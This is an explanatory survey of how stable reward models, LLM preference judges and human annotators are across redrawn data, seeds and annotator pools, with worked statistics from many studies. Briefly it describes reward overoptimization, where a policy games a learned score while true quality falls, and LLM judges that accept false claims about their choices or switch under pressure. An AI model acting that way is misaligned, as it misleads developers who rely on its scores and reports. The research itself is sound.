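# How stable are learned reward models and preference judges when their data and annotators are redrawn?

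## What is a learned preference judge, and what could be redrawn?

A learned preference judge is a model that decides, in place of a person, which of two texts is better. Developers of chat assistants need a great many of these decisions, both to train a language model to give answers people like and to rank it against other models. Human judgment is slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited number of human choices and use them to build a judge that can make the remaining decisions.

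A learned preference judge may be a reward model, which is a neural network trained on human choices to give any response a numerical score. It may be an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) instructed or trained to compare or grade responses. Or it may be a ranking that a leaderboard computes from many votes. Chance affects all of these. Different people might have rated the responses, training might have started from different random numbers, and a language model that writes its verdict word by word might have written a different one. A judge is stable to the extent that its verdicts would have been the same if these chance factors had been different.

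### From comparisons to scores

A learned preference judge is trained on preference comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a person or another model chose. Much later work uses variations of the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

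The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links these choices to scores. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The model then sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the margin. A's chance of winning is 50% at a margin of 0, 73% at a margin of 1, and 88% at a margin of 2.

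To build the reward model, engineers start from a pretrained language model, the base model. They take off the layer that predicts the next word and fit one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over all the comparisons. A pair that the network has right by a margin of 1 costs 0.31. The same pair the wrong way round costs 1.31, and pushes the weights nearly three times as hard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on score differences.

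Comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the network overfitted in a single pass, so the team switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt together. A count of the data available to redraw should therefore include ranked prompts as well as pairs.

The formula also relies on assumptions that often fail in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single score per response determines them, only the difference between scores counts, and it doesn't matter which annotator chose. The assumption about annotators matters most for stability. Suppose half of the annotator pool (the people whose comparisons the developers use) always prefers the shorter answer and the other half always prefers the longer. The best-fitting margin between the two answers is zero, as it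 would be if every annotator had tossed a coin. A new pool with a different mix of tastes would shift the margin in the first case but not in the coin-toss case.

Since only differences enter the formula, one can add a constant C(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt, and a different constant for every prompt, without moving a single preference probability:

(r(x, A) + C(x)) − (r(x, B) + C(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

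Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that comparisons can't identify a single reward model, only a family of equivalent ones. If one trained model scores two responses 3 and 2, and another scores them 13 and 12, their scores differ by ten points on each response, but both models give the first response a 73% chance of being preferred.

Developers usually fix the zero point of the scores by convention. OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstration answers averaged zero. This moves every prompt's scores by the same amount, so the differences between the prompts' constants remain. Eisenstein and colleagues needed a stricter convention because they wanted to combine several reward models into an ensemble by taking the median or minimum of their scores, and a minimum over models with different zero points is meaningless. They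 added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### Prompted judges and rankings from votes

An LLM judge needs no training on comparisons. An engineer writes an instruction, pastes in a question and two answers, and reads the verdict. The model's preferences come from its general training and the wording of the instruction. A trained reward model always returns the same score for the same text, but an LLM judge usually samples its output, so its verdict can vary. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable word at every step, while at temperature 1 it draws words according to their probabilities. The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict. When Eisenstein and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 as a judge, they presented each pair in both orders, sampled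 eight verdicts per order and took the majority.

Leaderboards such as Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, show a visitor answers from two language models and record the visitor's vote. The Bradley–Terry model uses these votes to estimate one strength for each language model and ranks them by strength. If model A takes three quarters of the votes against model B, the estimated difference in strength is log 3, or about 1.1, which corresponds to about 190 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Again, the votes determine only differences in strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that they determine these differences provided that the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any language model to any other. This condition fails, for example, when a language model has never lost a vote, and its strength then has no finite estimate.

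Leaderboards and reward models use the same formula, but a leaderboard has more data for each score because it has few contestants and many votes on each. A reward model has to score texts that appear in only a handful of comparisons or in none. A single network also produces every score, so changing one comparison can change the score of any text. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore warns that the classical theory of Bradley–Terry estimates does not apply directly to reward models.

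### What developers do with the scores

The policy is the language model that developers train, or whose responses they filter, to score well with the judge. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights, but each answer takes n times as much computation to produce. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

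Reinforcement learning can carry the policy a long way from sensible text, so developers charge it for the distance. They maximize

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy and π₀ the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the responses that the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. A larger λ holds the policy closer to its starting point, and a smaller one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, gives the optimizer more freedom to chase reward. The penalty does nothing to correct the scores. It only limits how far the policy can travel on the strength of them.

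Best-of-n also moves the output away from π₀, by a KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.8 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. These distances are comparable only within a method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-n to reach similar results.

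Gao and colleagues use the term "overoptimization" to mean optimizing a policy against a learned score so heavily that the policy's true quality levels off or falls. The learned score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice.

How far is too far depends on how many comparisons stand behind the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work in a simplified setting where the true qualities of responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation s. They prove that a policy with a KL budget of K, informed by M comparisons, can gain on average no more than

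s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond roughly K = log(pM) a larger budget buys nothing and risks overoptimization. Doubling the number of comparisons thus justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra budget. Independent qualities are a strong assumption, but the predicted shape also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters played the human and much smaller models learned from its choices. The bound concerns the average over possible data sets. How widely the outcome scatters from one data set to the next is a separate matter, and the one that redrawing addresses.

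Reward models no longer supply the whole training signal, as they more or less did for InstructGPT. Programs can often check answers in mathematics and code, and recent recipes rely heavily on such checks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers first ran large-scale training on checkable problems, then added reward models for general preferences in a final, mixed stage. Training still relies on learned judges for open-ended requests, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

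### What can be drawn again

To redraw is to sample one source of chance again and repeat the procedure with everything else held fixed. The main candidates are these:

- The prompts and comparisons. The same people, with the same instructions, judge a fresh sample of prompts and responses.
- The annotators. A new pool of people judges the same pairs. InstructGPT's contractors came through two vendors, Upwork and Scale AI, and had passed a screening test, so even "the same kind of people" takes some specifying.
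- The seed. This is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights of the new scoring layer and the order in which the comparisons arrive.
- The base model. The pretraining run could itself have come out differently. Few groups can afford to repeat one. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of Google's T5 model at each of three sizes, differing only in seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times for every task. The resulting grid of 25 models allows them to tell the effect of pretraining from the effect of fine-tuning.
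- The judge's own sampling. The same LLM judge gets the same question again. For *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers put each of 29 comparisons to two OpenAI models 50 times, shuffling the order of the answers as they went. The wording of the instruction and the order of the answers are further things to vary, and a careful experimenter varies them separately.

A study that redraws one of these gives no evidence about the others. For example, rerunning a training script with the same seed and data produces identical scores, apart from differences caused by hardware, but this doesn't show how much the scores would change with a new annotator pool.

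*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with two imaginary judges that each pick candidate A half the time. The first chooses at random on every call. The second always picks A under half of the possible wordings of the instruction and always picks B under the rest. Repeated calls with one wording reveal the first judge's variability but make the second look perfectly consistent.

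Feng and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.6-27B on 40 comparisons under 48 wordings, in both answer orders, with four calls for each combination. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the estimated chance that two identical calls disagree from 35% to under 1%, but their measure of how much verdicts depend on the wording rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. This is probably because each wording makes the judge slightly more likely to pick one answer, and at temperature 0 it picks that answer almost every time. An engineer who checked only repeated calls would have concluded that the judge had become much more stable and missed its greater sensitivity to wording.

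Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, compare ten "independently trained" reward models. According to their appendix, the ten are linear scoring layers on one shared, frozen base model, trained side by side on the same data, so little besides the layers' starting weights can have varied. The spread among the ten therefore comes from one narrow redraw and can't be used to estimate the effect of new comparisons, new annotators or a new base model.

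### How to measure the change

There are several ways to measure how far apart redrawn judges are. For reward models, the measures differ particularly in whether they are affected by the free constant C(x) or by a change of scale, such as when all of one model's scores are twice another's.

| Measure | What it compares across redraws | Does a constant per prompt alter it? | Does stretching the scores alter it? |
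|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores | The score of a single response | Yes | Yes |
| Variance of margins | The difference between two responses' scores | No | Yes |
| Flip rate | Which of two responses wins | No | No |
| Rank correlation | The order of several responses to one prompt | No | No |
| Best-of-n agreement | The top response out of n | No | No |
| Change in the policy | The language model that results from optimization | No | Only with a KL penalty |

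The variance of scores is the easiest measure to compute and the most misleading. Banerjee and colleagues measured the variance of both the scores and the margins between them for their ten scoring layers on RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the median variance of the better answer's score was 4.44, a standard deviation of about two points, while the median variance of the margin was 0.01. Nearly all of the apparent disagreement came from differences in the layers' zero points. On ordinary chat questions, the median variances were 3.81 for the score and 1.38 for the margin, so a good part of the disagreement concerned the choice between answers.

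How often verdicts change depends on how large the margin was to begin with, as well as on its variance. The flip rate measures this directly, as the share of comparisons whose verdict reverses after a redraw. If a pair's margin varies across redraws as a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the first response wins on average. A redrawn model reverses that verdict when its margin falls below zero, one standard deviation under the mean, which happens about 16% of the time. Two redrawn models disagree with each other when exactly one of them reverses it, which happens about 27% of the time (2 × 0.16 × 0.84). Both figures are commonly called the flip rate, so it matters whether a redrawn model is being compared with the average verdict or with a second redrawn model.

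With the standard deviation still at 1, two redrawn models disagree about 4% of the time when the mean margin is 2, and about 48% of the time when it is 0.25, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. A test set full of easy pairs will therefore make almost any reward model look stable. A low flip rate also doesn't show that the verdict is right. If the mean margin of 2 favours the worse response, nearly every redraw repeats the mistake, so agreement between redraws cannot reveal this shared error.

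Rank correlation extends the comparison from two responses to several. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, and it makes sense only within a prompt, since pooling prompts reintroduces the free constants. It can stay stable even when individual scores vary a lot. In an experiment from *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), an LLM judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's score rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, yet the correlation between the average scores and the responses' true levels of sycophancy stayed near 0.88. The design helped, because averaging five scores removes much of the noise and the responses came from three widely spaced levels that are hard to confuse.

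Best-of-n agreement is the share of prompts on which two reward models pick the same response out of n. With n = 2, it equals one minus the rate at which the two models disagree on pairs of the policy's own responses. Agreement is harder to reach with larger n, because the best few candidates may be nearly tied and two models choosing at random would agree only one time in n. Low agreement is harmless if the models pick different but equally good responses, but it is a serious problem if one of them picks a response that it has overrated.

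One has to look at the resulting policy to find out which it is. Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the probability, over draws of the reward model, that the optimized policy is no better by the true reward than the one it started from. This measure comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but it takes by far the most work, since every redraw needs its own optimization run and something must stand in for the true reward. Assessing one method on one language model took them 120 training runs, with twenty scoring layers and six KL targets.

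## Do people give the same preferences twice, and do they agree with each other?

Preference labels can change when a developer collects them again, because the same person may choose differently the second time or a different person may hold a different view. A developer can separate these cases by asking the same people twice, but not from a single label per annotator. Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair of responses favour response A. If everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 40% of the time, a person's two answers match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, each person's two answers always match.

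### Asking the same person again

AI researchers rarely ask people to judge the same pair of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, did so on a small scale. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer used their personal details. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They again preferred 34 of the 46 answers they had first called "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (58.6%).

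If every mismatch was a reversal and people err equally often each time, 68% agreement implies an error rate of 20% per answer, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 78%, but the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people took part, each supplying seven or eight comparisons. One careless participant could have moved the agreement rate by ten points. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

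The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward model, 291 of 821 usable judgments. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices correctly. By the same arithmetic, people who repeat 73.9% of their strong choices make an error about 15% of the time, so even a model that perfectly predicted their settled preferences would match only about 85% of their choices.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, in which 30 people in one experiment and 82 in another chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a new order.

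One repeated question in the second experiment split the answers 53% to 47%, yet participants gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time on average. If everyone had chosen at random between the two answers, that figure would have been about 59% over twenty repeats. A rough calculation from these averages attributes about 60% of the variation in answers to differences between people and 40% to people changing their own answers. On questions that nearly everyone answered alike, participants gave the same answer about 99% of the time. They were less consistent on questions they found difficult.

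The 86% has to be converted before it can be compared with the 68% from the ChatGPT users. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time gives matching answers on two occasions about 76% of the time, and 76% is within the uncertainty of the smaller study.

Preference datasets also contain accidental repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for similar items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases (36%). The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent in 56% of their cases. Since the overall rate is only 20%, the high individual rates must belong mostly to annotators with few repeats, whose rates rise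 sharply with one or two inconsistent scores.

The PluriHarms figure also needs caution because it comes from only seven pairs of requests. In four of them, one request was more harmful than the other, so different scores could be correct. The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. In those, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of nearly the same request.

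In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical each time. One annotator scored a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The classification relies on the researchers' reading of the content. It also covers only repeats with inconsistent scores, so it doesn't show how often repeats are inconsistent.

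Inconsistent annotators may also bias the combined verdict. The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not correct such a bias. The rating scale may explain part of the 13-point difference, though, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

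### Choice blindness

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold their choices by secretly changing them. Fifty online participants each chose the better chatbot response in 20 pairs. After four of these choices, participants saw the response they had rejected on the next page, labeled as their selection, and were asked to justify it. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. Thirty-nine of the fifty missed all four. Psychologists call this "choice blindness".

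The 91% is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than it seems. The page showed only one response, without its original label, so participants had to recognize the text from memory. Their justifications fitted the response they had originally chosen in 69 cases and the substitute in 42. The remaining 71 were too vague to assign. Someone who overlooks a swap might still make the same choice if asked again. Wu did not test this and lists test–retest stability as future work.

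Wu then tried the trick on fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025 that a developer might use in place of annotators. After each model chose a response and explained why, Wu told the model it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the error in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. A model could detect the error by matching text, because its first answer was still in the conversation. When that answer was only a letter, with no explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, although six models still detected nearly every error.

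In another version, the message stated the model's choice correctly but openly urged it to reconsider. This had a much larger effect, and the median model switched 91% of the time. The result matters for systems in which judges debate or receive feedback, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary judge, which returns one verdict and receives no objection, would repeat that verdict.

### How many wrong labels a reward model absorbs

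Wu's third experiment measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained reward models on this data from two base models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters, five seeds) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion parameters, three seeds).

DeBERTa's average margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma's halved when 32.6% were. Accuracy on the test comparisons changed much less. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%.

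This difference is largely what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If a share p of people prefer A and a fraction s of the labels get swapped, the recorded share for A becomes

1/2 + (1 − 2s)(p − 1/2).

With p = 90% and s = 10%, the recorded share is 82%. The best-fitting margin falls from 2.2 to 1.5, but A still wins. Random swaps shrink every margin towards zero but don't reverse any while s is below 50%. Accuracy depends only on which response wins, so it hardly changes. Real reward models get worse even when s is below 50%, because they learn from a limited number of labels and chance can more easily reverse a smaller margin.

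Accuracy can also stay steady while many verdicts change. With 10% of the labels swapped, the flip rate against the clean model was 11%, so about 6% of the test comparisons went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Retraining on clean labels with a new seed would also reverse some verdicts, so the swaps may not account for all the flips. The flip rate rose to 20% with 30% of the labels swapped and to 44% with 50% swapped.

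To test the effect on a policy, Wu ran best-of-n with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and measured quality with the clean reward model. The gain from selection shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with n. Wu presents this as damage that standard accuracy can't reveal, which is fair for the smaller losses at 10% and 20% wrong labels. But at 50%, accuracy had fallen to chance, which any developer who checked it would notice.

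The flip rate also depends on which labels are wrong. For DeBERTa, it was 40% when Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, and 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest margins. This is worrying because one would expect annotators to waver on close calls, but the test is harsher than wavering. Annotators who guessed would still get about half of the close calls right, whereas Wu reversed all of them. The result is a better guide to what happens when annotators share a bias on close calls.

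### Why annotators disagree with each other

Even if every annotator were perfectly consistent, a new pool of annotators could produce different labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously included only combined ones. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5.

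Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless no annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The original public release of HelpSteer2 excluded samples with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it saw more consensus than there was.

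The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
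| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Claims about what the chatbot can do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, difficulty and ambiguous prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements, which are therefore more than simple noise. The researchers were judging which causes were plausible, and they agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody asked the annotators to choose again, so we don't know whether someone who preferred the longer answer would still have preferred it a week later. Still, the kidney experiment shows that people can split almost evenly while mostly repeating their own answers, which supports the view that many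 disagreements are real.

Annotators may also disagree with the people whose judgment a developer wants. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators' scores were consistent with domain experts' scores about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for a group of AI annotators.

### What a majority vote can fix

Developers often collect several votes on a pair and train on the majority choice. Suppose that 60% of the population prefers A, and that everyone always answers according to their preference. A panel of three random people picks B if at least two of them prefer it, which happens with probability

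3 · 0.4² · 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

The panel therefore picks B, the less popular response, about 35% of the time. Adding two members lowers this only to about 32%. Two independent panels of three disagree when exactly one of them picks B, which happens about 46% of the time (2 × 0.352 × 0.648). Redrawing the annotators would therefore reverse nearly half of the labels on pairs like this, even if nobody changed their mind.

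Larger panels are more stable. If each vote has a 60% chance of going to A, a panel of 25 picks B about 15% of the time and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. If everyone really prefers A and the votes for B are mistakes, the larger panel almost always picks the response everyone prefers. If 40% of people really prefer B, it picks A just as often, but two in five users get the response they like less. More votes give a more precise estimate of that split but don't reduce the disagreement. When opinion is split evenly, two panels of any odd size disagree half the time.

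Training on the vote share (a soft label) instead of the majority choice preserves the split among annotators. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% share for response A corresponds to a reward margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A majority label records the same pair as a clear win for A, so the training loss keeps falling as A's margin grows. But even with soft labels, the margin alone can't distinguish disagreement from indifference.

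### Reward models that predict disagreement

Ideally, a reward model would give smaller margins to pairs that divide annotators than to pairs on which they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. Their model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores predicted an average margin of 1.57 points for pairs with high agreement and 1.22 for divided pairs. The average margin rose to 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. LLM judges were no better at recognizing disagreement on MultiPref, where they named a winner in 74% of divided pairs and 73% of pairs on which annotators agreed.

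The researchers also measured how well the margin identifies divided pairs. They used AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and training on every individual vote didn't help. The scores are probably low because a reward model must infer its margin for a new pair from features such as length, which people may prefer on average but still disagree about.

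Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the mean and variance of the scores people would give each response. It raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 and was as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model at picking the preferred response. A model that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy. Even with an AUROC of 0.65, a model orders about a third of such comparisons wrongly.

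The predicted variance describes variation in people's preferences, not variation across reward models trained on redrawn data. With unlimited data, those models might all predict that readers will disagree about a particular joke.

Pairwise votes alone also can't fully determine the spread. If the score that a random person gives a response is normal with mean r and standard deviation s, the probability of preferring A to B is

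Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 1 between the means, with both standard deviations equal to 1, gives A 76% of the votes. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves this 76% unchanged.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale with two "anchor" labels per response. One records whether the response clears a low threshold for quality, and the other whether it clears a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 50% chance of clearing the second, its reward must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If its chance of clearing the first were 98% instead, the standard deviation would be about 0.5.

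A model trained on MultiPref with one set of anchors reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels. The Bradley–Terry model was slightly ahead on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, at 59.3% to 58.2%. The anchors came from LLM judges or another reward model, so some of the gain may come from the information about quality that those models add. The anchors also can't be used to measure how far apart human opinions are. In reinforcement learning, models with anchors remained stable, but the policy soon deteriorated when the reward model predicted a spread without anchors or learned from majority labels.

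A normal distribution has a single peak, so it describes mild differences of opinion better than a split between two opposed camps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that 24% of HelpSteer2 responses received both low and high helpfulness ratings. Their model uses diffusion to turn random noise into a score step by step. Running it 32 times on one response gives 32 scores, which can form several clusters.

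For helpfulness, the model's generated scores were closer to the human ratings than a baseline that assigned every response the same overall distribution. For correctness, the baseline was closer on two of three distance measures. The generated scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings lay within one point of each other, so the model picked up some real disagreement but often predicted it where annotators nearly agreed.

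Skipping the 30% of comparisons the model was least certain about raised its accuracy on one helpfulness test from 80.8% to 88.1%. An ordinary reward model would also gain accuracy by skipping the comparisons where its two scores are closest, so this improvement alone doesn't show that predicting the full distribution is worthwhile.

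## How much does a reward model change when it is retrained?

Reward models from two training runs can disagree even if every preference label stays the same. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check, often fails to reveal this because it changes little from run to run. The amount of disagreement depends on whether the developer changes the seed, the comparisons or the base model.

### A new seed

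Eisenstein and colleagues designed their grid of T5 models to separate the effects of two random seeds. The pretraining seed set a base model's initial weights and which part of a large web corpus it was trained on, because no run was long enough to cover the whole corpus. The fine-tuning seed set the random choices in the later training on comparisons. The models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. They were trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts for one task, and on choices between a chat assistant's replies for another.

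The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when two of these models scored the same n responses from a policy, they often gave different responses the highest score. The table shows how often the largest models agreed on the top response.

| Responses to choose from | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different pretraining seeds | Replies, same pretraining seed | Replies, different pretraining seeds | Agreement by chance |
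|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 75% | 67% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% | 6% |
| 32 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% | 3% |

When reward models scored two responses, changing only the fine-tuning seed changed which one scored higher in 14% of cases. Changing the pretraining seed as well raised this to 22% for summaries and 19% for replies. When there were 16 responses, models with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time, at every model size.

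Larger reward models did not agree with each other more often when retrained. Among models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds, agreement on the best of 16 summaries fell from 70% at 220 million parameters to 57% at 3 billion. Among models with different pretraining seeds, agreement stayed between 39% and 45%. The fine-tuning seed therefore mattered more in the larger models, although even the largest were small by current standards.

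As in Wu's experiment with swapped labels, accuracy can stay steady while many verdicts change. If two reward models each match the annotators on 71% of comparisons and disagree with each other on 22%, each is the only one to match on 11%. (The real models may have disagreed less on the held-out comparisons, since the 22% comes from the policy's own responses.)

Picking a different winner does little harm if both winners are good. Eisenstein and colleagues had the other reward models score each model's winner. For the largest models, a random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 according to the model that picked it, 2.63 according to models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 according to models with a different one. The gain over a random summary was thus about three quarters as large when measured by models with a different pretraining seed. The shortfall is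 largely a selection effect, because taking the highest of 64 scores favours summaries that the model overrates. Even the smaller gain may be overstated, since all the models were trained on the same comparisons and could overrate the same things.

Disagreement between reward models grew further during reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt after every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, particularly when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. The policy was producing text less and less like the text in the comparisons, on which the reward models had learned to agree.

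Seeds also matter for a larger and more recent base model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model five times on the public UltraFeedback comparisons, changing only the seed. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The overall score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, but scores on the individual parts of the test varied more, with standard deviations of 1.9 points on factual accuracy, 3.6 on safety, and 7.2 on a part that tests how the model handles similar answers. Five more runs with the seed fixed at 42 varied by 0.4 points overall and by no more than 0.8 on any part, so differences caused by hardware were small.

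Repeated runs with one seed can give consistent scores that are not typical of other seeds. Training with seed 42 raised the safety score by 54.6 points on average, compared with 45.3 points across the five different seeds. A developer who reran only seed 42 would have seen a steady safety score about 9 points above the five-seed average. That gap is about two and a half standard deviations, large enough that some other difference between the two sets of runs may have contributed. The overall score improved by almost the same amount in both sets, averaging 29.2 and 29.8 points, because seed 42 did worse than average on other parts.

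Melikidze and colleagues count a difference of at least 2 points on this benchmark as significant. This threshold is lenient for comparing single runs, because with a standard deviation of 1.1 points per run, two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

Benchmark scores don't show which verdicts are likely to change. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, each with the data in a different random order. They then calculated the mean and standard deviation of each pair's margin across the ten models.

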